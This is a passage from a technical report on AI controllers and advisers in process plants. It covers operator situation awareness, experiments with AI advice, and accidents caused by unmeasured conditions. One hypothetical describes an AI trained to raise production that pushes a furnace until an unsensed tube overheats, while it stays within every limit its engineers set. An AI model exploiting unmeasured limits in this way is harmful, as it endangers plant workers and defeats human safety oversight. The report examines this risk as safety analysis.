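More recent advocates stress what AI can show people. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on people and machines in industry, describes systems that put complex data in context and recommend actions while a person keeps the final decision. It says that operators with such tools make faster, better-informed decisions. It also warns that theory in this field is well ahead of evidence from real sites, and that academics and industrial experts differ over how trust, oversight and control work in practice.

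The fouled reactor shows why the benefit is plausible, however strong or weak the evidence for it is. A program that compares the valve opening with its usual range could flag the problem within a day or so, while a crew watching the temperature would see nothing. The program gives operators more information, and because it doesn't control anything, they get as much practice as before. This is much safer than having an AI control the valve while a person watches.

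Advice from a computer also has drawbacks. Bainbridge says that people following it react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. She also quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people were willing to let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Operators who behaved like this with an AI controller would miss the chance to practise during quiet periods, then take over when the plant was hardest to run.

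### HSE's ThinkSHARP research

HSE is now studying how cognitive offloading affects human performance in major hazard industries and critical infrastructure. Cognitive offloading means using a tool for mental work that a person would otherwise do. The project, called ThinkSHARP, is one of HSE's priorities for 2026/27.

HSE's contract notice, *ThinkSHARP* (2025), awards the fieldwork to a small company, Emlyn Square, for £49,800 before tax. The work is estimated to run from 3 December 2025 to 20 April 2026. It consists of interviews, surveys and an industry workshop, with the University of Nottingham helping to apply two risk-analysis frameworks, STPA and SOTEC, to high-hazard industries. Emlyn Square had already worked with HSE on SAFEHAZ, a project on the safe use of AI in high-hazard environments. SAFEHAZ was one of 20 projects to receive a seed grant of up to £200,000, according to the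 UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. The institute is also funding ThinkSHARP, through its Challenge Fund.

In a 27 March bulletin, HSE (2026) invited people in process industries and critical infrastructure to complete an anonymous ten-minute survey by 17 April and to volunteer for interviews. HSE does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

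The survey asks engineering and safety professionals how they use AI tools to make decisions and solve problems. Their answers could show how much people in these industries already rely on AI to think for them. The answers will be less informative about a console operator who has watched an AI run a column for six months, and a questionnaire cannot measure whether that operator would notice a failure in time.

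## What have experiments with operators found?

To test whether operators can intervene in time, researchers let automation run a simulated system for a while, make the automation fail, and record how quickly and how well people take over. Psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with volunteers and fairly simple tasks. One study with licensed nuclear operators led to a dispute about what would make a fair test. More recently, a European team tested AI advice in a simulated chemical plant.

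### Recovering when automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. In some conditions people made every decision themselves, in others they could accept or overrule the program's choice, and in the most automated condition they left the whole task to it. Then the program failed and they had to decide unaided. People in the more automated conditions had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide.

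The participants' perception held up fairly well, but their comprehension suffered. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, which is close to Bainbridge's argument that people learn the state of a plant by controlling it. The experiment supports the direction of that argument, but plants can't use it to estimate how many minutes an operator would lose, because choosing a route in a laboratory is too different from steadying a column.

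Endsley and Kaber split a control task into four jobs: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked through simulations in which a computer did some or all of these jobs and sometimes failed. Automating the carrying out of actions improved performance most while everything worked. It also did the most harm when the automation failed, because people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Automating the choice alone lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

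So more automation does not always reduce the operator's awareness; the effect depends on which job the person gives up. An AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi does all four jobs, including the one that hurt recovery most when it was automated.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked each system by its "degree of automation", which rises when a computer takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and usually had less work while the automation functioned. When it failed, they performed worse, and their situation awareness was lower. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying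 that the bigger the tree, the harder it falls.

The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and chose an action. An AI that filters alarms is only analysing information, while one that recommends closing a valve has chosen an action, even though a person still moves the valve. This pattern is somewhat at odds with Endsley and Kaber's finding that automating the choice raised awareness. The meta-analysis also grouped results by whether they were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

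### The dispute over nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators and did not find it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they varied the degree of automation in a simulated nuclear control room and concluded that a pattern found mostly in simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work. That is plausible. Unlike a student with one screen and one task, a licensed operator has years of experience, written procedures, colleagues and hundreds of other instruments, and so may still know what the plant is doing after handing over one task.

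Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result. They argued that the nuclear study used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and may have had too few operators to detect an effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern.

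The study recorded only one side of the trade-off, and the missing measure of routine performance is a serious gap. It also had few operators, and a small study will often miss a real effect. But the reply does not show that licensed operators suffer from the lumberjack effect, and 18 experiments can't settle whether they do, because the tasks were mostly simpler.

A proper test would keep the plant and the job the same and vary only how much the automation does. In at least one condition the automation would only analyse information, and in at least one other it would also choose the action. The test would record performance both while the automation works and after it fails. The failure should come without warning after a long reliable run. Each person's first failure is the most informative, because people who have seen the automation fail will watch it more closely. The test also needs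 a measure of situation awareness that both sides of the debate accept, and agreeing on one is difficult.

### How researchers measure situation awareness

No instrument reads situation awareness directly. Researchers question people, ask them to rate themselves, or track what they look at.

**Freezing the simulation** is the basis of Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks factual questions, such as what the level in the reboiler is, whether it is rising or falling, and whether it will reach the alarm limit in the next five minutes. The answers can be checked against the simulator's data, so nobody has to judge them. The drawback is that the test depends on memory. A good operator may not remember the level but know exactly which screen shows it, and in a real control room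 that is often enough.

SPAM (the situation present assessment method) avoids this by asking questions while the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The experimenter usually times the answers, on the theory that someone who understands the situation will find the information faster. But answering questions while busy adds to the person's work. In the chemical plant experiment below, some participants found the questions intrusive, particularly when they were short of time or facing many alarms.

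With SART, the situation awareness rating technique, people rate themselves after the task on ten scales. Three scales cover how demanding the situation was, four cover how much attention they had to give it, and three cover how well they understood it. The score is

understanding − (demand − supply of attention)

Suppose an operator's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for attention, which gives a SART score of 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. If an AI makes the upset feel calmer, so that demand falls to 6 and nothing else changes, the score rises to 29, although the operator understands the plant no better. SART also cannot detect a confident mistake, because an operator who has misread the plant will not know to give a low rating.

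Eye tracking shows where people look and for how long, without interrupting them, but the results are hard to interpret. A long look at the pressure reading may mean close attention or confusion. A person can also look straight at a number without taking it in, as Bainbridge observed of operators keeping a log.

The measures can therefore give different results even when each works as intended. An operator who follows advice well but doesn't know why it works could give themselves a high rating on SART, fail a SAGAT question about the cause, and have an eye-tracking record with many long looks at the advice panel.

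### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment on AI so far, which researchers in Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria ran as part of a European project called CISC. Ninety-two people aged 21 to 61, with an average age of 25, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were master's students in chemical engineering in Turin, and a few were doctoral candidates or professors. After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person handled three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes.

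The team divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first had procedures on paper and a list of alarms all in white. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and procedures on screen. The fourth had the same as the third plus AI advice, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the advice.

In the easiest upset, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally fills the space left as a pump draws methanol out, so when the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls. Air can then leak in and form a flammable mixture, or the tank can collapse inwards. The operator has to set the nitrogen flow manually. In the second upset, the nitrogen supply itself fails, and the operator must switch to a backup that starts slowly and turn down the pump in the meantime. The third upset is much harder.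 A cooling fault could overheat the reactor, and it sets off many alarms. The operator cannot repair the fault from the control room, so they have to call the supervisor, who sends a field operator, and keep the reactor within limits until the scenario ends.

The AI combines two methods. A probability model built largely from the plant's physics checks for faults and recommends a range of values for the action with the best expected result. A reinforcement learning agent then picks an exact value. The AI always shows the range, but adds the exact value only if it falls inside that range. In the first upset, for example, the model recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, the agent suggests 5.6, and the participant moves the valve.

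AI advice made participants much faster in the two easier upsets. With on-screen procedures, they took an average of 276 seconds from the start of the first fault to switch the nitrogen valve to manual, compared with 107 seconds with AI advice. In the second upset, the averages were 267 and 63 seconds. These gaps are about 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment with people. Part of the gain came from earlier warning, because the AI could point out the fault before the alarm sounded. This gave participants more time to act, in addition to reducing the time they needed.

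Times varied widely around these averages. With AI, the standard deviation in the first upset was 131 seconds, larger than the average, so some people must have switched almost at once while others took several minutes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion, which may be one reason for the variation. Others skipped steps in the advice. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some tried to follow both the procedures and the advice, thought they conflicted and gave up on the AI.

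The advantage largely disappeared in the third upset. Amazu and colleagues found in *Managing the unexpected* that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms than those with on-screen procedures alone, but the groups did not differ significantly on any other measure. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to do so.

### Did situation awareness rise or fall?

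Accounts of the experiment conflict on whether the AI raised or lowered situation awareness. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared the AI group with a group that had on-screen procedures. Their abstract and conclusion state that the AI increased situation awareness, but their results and discussion report lower awareness in the AI group. Another analysis by the team, apparently of the same people and scenarios, also found a decrease. The conflict is therefore in how the researchers described one experiment, rather than between two experiments with different results.

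Abbas and colleagues found that people with the AI had clearly lower awareness as measured by the overall SPAM score, but found no significant difference on any of the ten SART scales. They suggest that their eye-tracking data support an increase in awareness, but the data are ambiguous. People with the AI looked at one place for longer, made smaller and slower eye movements and had smaller pupils. Abbas and colleagues say this could mean that the group was more focused or that it found the task less engaging.

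The SPAM result has problems of its own. Researchers did not time the answers. They listened to people thinking aloud and scored what they heard from 1 to 5. They asked each participant three questions per scenario, and the two groups did not get the same ones:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **First question (perception)** | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI's advice about? |
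| **Second question (comprehension)** | Why is this alarm active, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| **Third question (projection)** | What will change now that you have acted, and why? | The same |
| **Usual time of the first question** | Minute 6 | As early as minute 2 |

On the first question, the AI group scored significantly lower. But that group had often had four minutes less to understand the upset, and the question was about the AI, not the plant, so someone who understood the tank well but had ignored the advice panel could have scored low. The groups did not differ significantly on the second question.

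The third question is the most useful because everyone got the same wording, and the AI group also scored significantly lower on it. People who had followed the AI were worse at explaining what their action would do. Bainbridge would expect this of someone who carries out an action without having worked it out themselves. The result is not conclusive, because the people scoring the answers could hardly avoid knowing who had the AI and may have expected less from that group.

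Another finding may explain where the idea of an increase came from. Within the AI group, people who followed the advice more closely had higher SPAM scores, and Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that closer use of the AI goes with better awareness. But the researchers had asked this group what the advice was, so the people following it naturally gave better answers.

The experiment gives moderate evidence that people with AI advice understood process upsets less well but handled the easier ones faster. Their weaker understanding did no visible harm in the experiment because the advice was good.

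### Predicting who will fail

Amazu and colleagues used data from 87 of the participants in the same experiment to test whether ordinary plant records could predict success or failure in each upset. They chose records that a real control system could keep without cameras or wearable sensors: how many alarms sounded, how many the participant acknowledged, how many plant screens they opened, and how long they took to act. They also included the scenario and the type of support.

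Of the two models, a type of Bayesian network (a map of how variables depend on one another) was right 89.5% of the time and a logistic regression was right 86% of the time. Predicting success every time would have been right about 72% of the time, since that share of the attempts in the test data succeeded. The network caught about 18 of every 23 failures and raised 3 or 4 false alarms for every 59 successes.

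The number of alarms was the strongest predictor in the network, followed by the scenario. Neither result is very surprising, and the first is partly circular, because more alarms sound when an operator loses control of a reactor. A count taken over the whole scenario therefore includes the results of the failure it is supposed to predict. It would be more useful for a plant to know how well the model predicts failure after two minutes, when a supervisor could still help. Abbas and colleagues come closer to testing this with a third model, which follows the records as they build up. They report that it identified failures in the hard upset with 95.8% accuracy, often well before the scenario ended.

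Reaction time did not help to predict which operators would fail to save the plant in these scenarios, even though the AI's clearest benefit was a faster first action. Switching a valve to manual sooner is still valuable if time is short.

The two models also disagree about how much the AI helps. All groups almost always succeeded in the first upset, so the differences are in the other two:

| Estimated chance of success | Second upset, network | Second upset, regression | Third upset, network | Third upset, regression |
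|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, white alarms | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, coloured alarms | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the third upset, the AI group ranks third out of four in the network and first in the regression. This is probably because the regression seems to treat the groups as a scale from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient, which forces each added tool to change the odds in the same direction. The network can estimate each group separately, and in its results the group with paper procedures and coloured alarms is well ahead. The network is therefore the better guide to this comparison, though its figures are rough because each group had about 21 people.

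The directly measured failure rates support weaker conclusions than either model does. Coloured alarms significantly reduced failures in the hard upset. Adding AI advice to on-screen procedures made no significant difference in any scenario. The AI may still have helped, because an experiment with 21 people in each group is likely to detect only a large effect. If 35% of people succeed without the AI, it would have to raise that to about 77% for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change.

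When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires, SART scores strongly predicted failure and SPAM scores did not. But participants filled in SART after each scenario, when many must have known how it had gone, and the simulator displayed a message about success or failure at the end. Participants who knew they had failed probably rated their understanding lower, so the result doesn't establish that SART is the better measure.

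### Very little evidence is about AI that acts

In the formaldehyde experiment, the AI never controlled anything. Participants moved every valve themselves, so they stayed in the control loop even when following instructions. They had known the plant for about an hour and were expecting trouble. An operator at Yokkaichi may have watched an AI run the tower for months, and has no reason to expect a failure on any given shift.

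The AI also never failed in this experiment. In all three upsets, ordinary equipment failed while the AI kept working, and the researchers treated its suggested values as the best available. The experiment therefore addresses only the part of the lumberjack dispute about performance while the automation works. To test performance when it fails, the researchers could have had the AI recommend the wrong nitrogen flow and recorded how many people noticed. The lower scores on the third question suggest that some would have missed the error.

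Abbas and colleagues propose an AI that would monitor the operator's behaviour, predict when the operator was about to fail, and offer to take over the controls. It would take over only if the operator confirmed. The researchers have not tested this arrangement with people. One clear difficulty is that the operator would have to consider the offer carefully just when the AI has predicted that they can't cope.

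The older experiments are therefore the main evidence about automation that acts. They suggest slower and poorer recovery, but they used rule-based programs and simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is also a reason not to assume that licensed operators would behave the same way. None of these studies gives a failure rate that a plant could use in a calculation.

This report's first calculation depends on how often operators miss an alarm after months of watching an AI. A trial could measure this by having one group run a simulated column manually while another watches an AI run it, then causing the same control failure once for every operator. If missed alarms rose from one in ten to one in two, about 20 operators in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. If they rose only to one in five, which would still double the demands on the safety instrumented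 system, the trial would need about 200 operators in each group for the same chance, and a refinery unit with one console operator on each of five shifts has only five.

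## How can a plant be unsafe without any alarm?

A trial like that would measure how often operators miss an alarm, so it would not cover cases where no alarm sounds. In some of the best-known industrial accidents, operators had no alarm on the real problem because the instruments did not register it. The main cases are an oil refinery at Texas City in 2005, a fuel depot at Buncefield in England in the same year, and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. None of them involved AI, but they are relevant because an AI controller works from the same kinds of instruments as an operator.

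### What an alarm needs

An alarm needs a measurement that tracks the condition and a threshold that triggers it. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes a distillation column that normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure and can withstand 5.3 bar. Its high-pressure alarm sounds at 0.9 bar. If the pressure sensor sticks at 0.6, the column can reach 5.3 bar without the alarm sounding, even though the alarm itself is working.

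An unmeasured condition is a plant state that no working instrument measures directly, so nobody can set an alarm on it. The reading is missing or wrong, or nobody has compared it with another one. In the fouled reactor, by contrast, the temperature reading was correct, but a good controller kept it from showing the fault.

| What is wrong | What the operator has on the screen | Example |
|---|---|---|
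| No instrument | Nothing | A leak from an unmonitored pipe |
| Condition outside the instrument's range | A value that no longer follows the condition | Texas City: liquid far above the level gauge |
| Stuck or failed instrument | A steady, plausible value | Buncefield: a tank gauge that stopped moving |
| Signal shows the command, not the position | "Closed", while the valve is open | Three Mile Island: a relief valve |
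| Dangerous combination of normal values | Every value within its limits | Too much fuel vapour for the amount of air |

The simplest case is a missing instrument. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* describes a refinery pipe near the mouth of the Loire that leaked while a ship was loading in March 2008. Nothing monitored the pipe remotely, and 478 tonnes escaped in the five hours before a person on a barge saw oil on the water. In another case, at an ammonia plant in 1997, a vessel had local level control but no alarm. A false signal closed the outlet, the vessel filled, and the control room operator found out from the smell. In 16% of the 325 automation-related accidents the ministry studied, a missing automatic system had caused the accident or made it worse.

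Unsafe combinations of normal readings are harder to anticipate. Suppose a reactor normally receives 40 to 60 cubic metres of fuel vapour an hour and 900 to 1,100 of air, and the mixture can ignite above 6% vapour. At 60 of vapour and 900 of air, both flows are normal, but the mixture is 6.25% vapour and can ignite. The control system could easily calculate this percentage and sound an alarm when it is too high, but only if somebody has realised that it matters. This is one reason to list such conditions in the safety case.

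### Texas City: the reading fell as the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped in liquid for more than three hours with the outlet shut. The tower overflowed, flammable liquid poured from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed what the operators could have known.

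The tower was 52 metres tall. According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), its level gauge covered 1.5 metres near the base and ended 2.7 metres up. Even in perfect condition, the gauge could not have distinguished 3 metres of liquid from 50.

The gauge worked by buoyancy. A long weight hung in the liquid, and the higher the liquid rose along it, the less the weight pulled on its support. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, adding more no longer changed the pull, so the gauge's reading depended only on the liquid's density.

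The CSB tested the gauge and found that, when submerged, it would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. Its figures fit a simple formula:

reading = 100% × relative density ÷ 0.705

The liquid in the tower had a relative density of about 0.67 when cold, which gives a gauge reading of 95%. At about 150 °C, the temperature at the base when the tower overflowed, the density was 0.55 and the reading 78%. Heating the tower therefore lowered the reading, regardless of how much liquid was in it. The data sheet for calibrating the gauge dated from 1975, when the tower had handled a different liquid.

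The console operator saw the level reading fall slowly from 97% to 78%. He believed it because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up.

One alarm, set for a reading of 72%, or 2.3 metres, did sound at 3:09 in the morning, while the night shift was filling the tower. Somebody acknowledged it, and it stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. Operators routinely filled the tower past this alarm because too little liquid could shut down or damage the furnace. In 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including this one, the level went above the gauge's range. Operators could learn very little from an alarm that was on at every start-up and stayed on whether the liquid was at 4 metres or 48.

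A separate switch should have triggered another alarm at 2.4 metres, but its parts were worn and misaligned, and it did not work that night. The day operator took the lack of a second alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped. A sight glass on the tower would have let someone check the gauge by eye, but it had been too dirty to read for years.

A working switch might not have prevented the disaster. It would have sounded during the night, when the crew was overfilling the tower on purpose, and they might well have acknowledged that alarm too. But it would still have been on in the morning, so the operator could not have taken its silence as a sign that the level was safe. The operator needed a measurement higher up the tower or a pressure sensor at its base to distinguish an ordinary overfilled start-up from a disaster. The weight of 48 metres of this liquid adds about 2.8 bar at the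 base, compared with less than 0.2 bar for the 2.7 metres the gauge could measure.

### Comparing flow in with flow out

The control system already had enough data to reveal the excess. At 10:10 the screens showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. A barrel is 0.159 cubic metres. The tower's inside diameter was 3.81 metres, so its cross-section was 11.4 square metres.

(20,000 − 4,100) × 0.159 ÷ 24 ≈ 105 cubic metres an hour

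105 ÷ 11.4 ≈ 9.2 metres an hour

If both flows had stayed the same, an operator who started from the displayed level of 2.7 metres would have got the figures in the third column:

| Time | Level on the screen | Level worked out from the displayed flows | Actual level, from the CSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 am | 97% (2.7 m) | 2.7 m | About 4 m |
| 11:16 am | 93% (2.6 m) | 16 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 88% (2.6 m) | 21 m | 30 m |
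| 12:42 pm | 80% (2.4 m) | 29 m | 43 m |

The calculated levels are too low, but they are accurate enough to show that the display was wrong. By 11:16, two hours before the explosion, the calculated height of the liquid was six times the displayed height.

Part of the error comes from the false outflow reading. The outlet valve was shut, as the operator knew, and little or nothing was leaving. With no outflow, the calculated level rises 11.6 metres an hour from the true 4 metres and reaches 20 metres at 11:16, the same as the CSB's figure. After that, the actual level rises above the calculated one, largely because liquid expands when heated.

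The operator might have attributed 8,000 barrels a day of the difference to vapour, because about 40% of the feed normally leaves the top of the tower that way. The other 7,900 barrels a day would still have raised the level by 4.6 metres an hour and taken it past the top of the gauge within minutes.

He did not do this calculation. The CSB found that inflow and outflow appeared on different screens, that the start-up procedure did not call for a balance, and that operators' training did not cover one. He was also running two other process units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

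When the pressure rose sharply at 12:41, the crew blamed overheating and let out some gas. The operator then began opening the outlet valve, but no liquid left the tower until 12:59. Draining the tower was the right action, but by then it also did harm. The hot liquid leaving the base passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the upper part of the tower heated up quickly and its contents expanded. The tower overflowed at 1:14. BP's investigators, quoted in EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, concluded that the accident would not have happened if the outflow had started as soon as feeding resumed.

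Ordinary automatic control would probably have prevented it too, even with the faulty gauge. The written procedure required the operator to put the outlet valve in automatic, with a set point of 50%. The submerged gauge never read below 78%, so the controller would have kept opening the valve. Operators avoided automatic mode during start-ups because the level swung so much.

A flow balance can miss a problem if its meters are wrong. At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, liquid also ran into a column for hours with the outlet shut. The outflow meter, level gauge and valve position indicator were all wrong, so a flow balance might have looked normal. HSE still recommended that control screens include a flow balance, and the CSB told the Texas City refinery to display one clearly and fit several level indicators on its towers. By March 2025, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary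 of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the board had closed every recommendation except one to the US workplace safety regulator.

### Buncefield and Three Mile Island

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at Buncefield, a depot north of London. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major hazard sites, states that the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. Three alarms depended on that gauge, and none could sound because the reading had stopped below their thresholds. Staff relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and the tank overflowed by 5:37. The vapour exploded just after six, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

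An independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded an alarm. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the maintenance company thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch could not work. Nobody could have told this from the control room, because a working switch is also silent until the tank is too full.

The stuck gauge was easier to spot. Petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). At that rate, about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, flowed in after the gauge stuck and before the tank overflowed, while the displayed level did not change. An alarm that sounded whenever a filling tank's displayed level did not rise for ten minutes would have given staff more than two hours' warning.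 The gauge had also been sticking on and off since August.

On 28 March 1979, a light on a control panel misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system had opened as it should when the pressure rose, then stuck open. The light went out because the control system had cut the power that held the valve open, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve in the same line, and about half of the reactor core melted.

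More than a hundred alarms went off in the control room in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, but none indicated that the relief valve was open, and no instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself. A sensor on the valve would have shown the operators its position.

### What AI changes

An AI controller cannot compensate for an instrument that does not exist. The French Ministry of Ecology found that sensors contributed to about 3% of industrial accidents, and the processing of their signals, including the work of people in control rooms, contributed to about 1%. AI takes over some of that processing. Even if it did so perfectly, it would not prevent most sensor failures, and it could make an unmeasured condition more dangerous in some ways.

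An AI can push a plant towards a limit that nobody measures. Suppose a furnace heats oil in eight tubes, and the metal weakens above 600 °C. Only two tubes have temperature sensors, and both read 560 °C. An AI trained to increase production could raise the heat until they read 595 °C, while a tube without a sensor, where the oil flows a little more slowly, reaches 620 °C. The AI would still be within every limit its engineers set. An experienced operator might have kept the furnace cooler out of habit or caution, but nothing rewards the AI for keeping that margin.

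Conventional optimising controllers also run plants close to their limits. A learned controller can find more ways to do this, including combinations of settings that no operator has tried. Rule-based limits like those at Yokkaichi help, but they can only apply to valve positions, set points and quantities that an instrument measures or a model estimates.

A **soft sensor** is a model that estimates a quantity no instrument measures from quantities that instruments do measure. For example, it might estimate the impurity in a product from the temperature inside the column. A good soft sensor makes it possible to set an alarm for a condition that isn't measured directly.

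A soft sensor can be badly wrong in conditions outside its training data. Suppose the data cover temperatures from 95 to 105 °C, where the impurity rises steadily from 1% to 3%, and the alarm is set at 5%. At 112 °C, a model that extends this line estimates 4.4%, so no alarm sounds, but the true impurity could be 8% if it rises much faster above 105 °C. Some other models average past results, so their estimates never exceed the highest value in their training data. Such a model, trained on the Texas City gauge's readings, could not have estimated a level of 48 metres.

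The Texas City gauge failed in a similar way. It calculated the level from the pull on a support, using a rule that was correct only for a certain density and up to 2.7 metres. Anyone who looked up the gauge's range could have found the 2.7-metre limit. The limits of a trained model are harder to find. The software can check whether each input is within the range of the training data, but the combination can be new even when every input is in range. A soft sensor's output also keeps changing with its inputs when it is wrong, so it doesn't show the flat line that could have revealed the Buncefield gauge's failure.

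**An AI's data may show a valve's commanded position instead of its actual one**, as the panel at Three Mile Island did. If the valve sticks, the data will show a movement that never happened. A model that uses the data as input will then calculate from a false position, and training a model on the data will build in the same error. Engineers can avoid this by also giving the AI the measured position, if the valve has a position sensor.

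AI can also increase the number of systems that depend on one sensor. At Texas City, the same gauge supplied the display, one of the two level alarms and the automatic control of the outlet valve. In a newer plant, an AI controller, a soft sensor, a fault detector and an assistant that advises the operator could all use the same reading. Their outputs would then agree, and an operator could easily mistake this for four separate confirmations.

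Relying on the same sensor can make an operator and an AI monitor much more likely to miss the same fault. Suppose each misses one fault in ten. If they fail independently, they both miss one fault in 100. If half of each one's misses come from the same bad sensor, they both miss about one in 19. A better AI would not reduce that rate much, because most of the joint misses come from the sensor. A second sensor of a different type would help more.

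### Can anomaly detection fill the gap?

Anomaly detection is the obvious way for AI to help. A program learns how the plant's measurements normally move together and flags departures from that pattern, so engineers don't have to set a threshold for each danger in advance. This should work well for cases like Buncefield, where the level reading stayed flat while the tank was filling, and for faults in which every reading is within its limits but the combination is unusual.

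The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the plant once a minute and wrongly finds a fault in 0.1% of checks. That sounds very accurate, but there are 525,600 minutes in a year:

525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year

This is about ten false alarms a week from one monitor. Together, 1,000 such monitors, each watching a different instrument, would average about one a minute.

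Dangerous faults are far rarer. At HSE's limit of one dangerous control failure per 100,000 hours, the monitor would produce 6,000 false alarms for each real failure. If it caught that failure, the operator would have to pick it out of 6,001 alarms. Even on a plant with one dangerous fault a year, only one alarm in 527 would be genuine, so an operator who dismissed an alarm would nearly always be right.

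These figures are calculated as if each check were independent. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, because an unusual but harmless condition, such as a new feedstock, can last for hours. Operators would then have fewer episodes to deal with, but each would last longer, and they could miss a real fault during one.

Checking less often would reduce the number of false alarms. A monitor with the same error rate that checks once an hour would give about nine a year. Hourly checks would be too slow for a fast reaction, but the Texas City tower took more than three hours to overflow. The site can also send less urgent findings to a maintenance engineer instead of the operator. The Buncefield gauge stuck repeatedly over several months, and an engineer with a weekly list of stuck gauges could have dealt with it in plenty of time. Faulty instruments are also much more common than dangerous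 failures, so a larger share of those messages would be genuine.

Problems with training data are harder to fix. The Texas City managers had not treated any of the previous 18 start-ups as abnormal, although the level had gone beyond the gauge's range in most of them. A program trained on those records would have learned that a high level reading with an active alarm was normal for a start-up. It might still have detected three hours of feed with no outflow, if it had learned how the two flows usually compare. A flow balance would have caught the problem without any training, because liquid that enters and doesn't leave must still be inside. Where engineers can write down a physical rule like this, it is the better first choice, and anomaly detection can then be used for faults that no rule covers.

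Suppliers describe the technology more confidently. ControlRooms, based in Austin, Texas, announced a system of AI agents in September 2026. In a press release carried by Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company claims that the system finds hidden anomalies across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms sound, and that it filters out false positives. The company says the system is live at more than 30 plants. It gives no false alarm rate, share of real faults missed or typical warning time, so readers cannot repeat the calculation above for this system.

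The company also says that every alert and every operator response makes its agents smarter. That could reduce false alarms if operators dismiss only the alerts that are safe to ignore. But operators at Texas City had grown used to start-ups with too much liquid in the tower, so a system that learned from their responses could have learned not to alert them to it.

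## How long does the plant leave for someone to act?

An alert that comes before any alarm helps only if the operator still has time to act. That time depends on how far the plant is from danger and how fast it is getting closer. Engineers already calculate this time for automatic trips, and the same calculation works for operators, but counting from the wrong moment can more than double the result.

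### Two starting points

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety system does not act. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the standard describes this time as a property of the process only, so a faster sensor or a better operator cannot lengthen it. An AI controller is part of the control system, so the process safety time starts when the AI makes a bad decision, just as it does when a pump fails.

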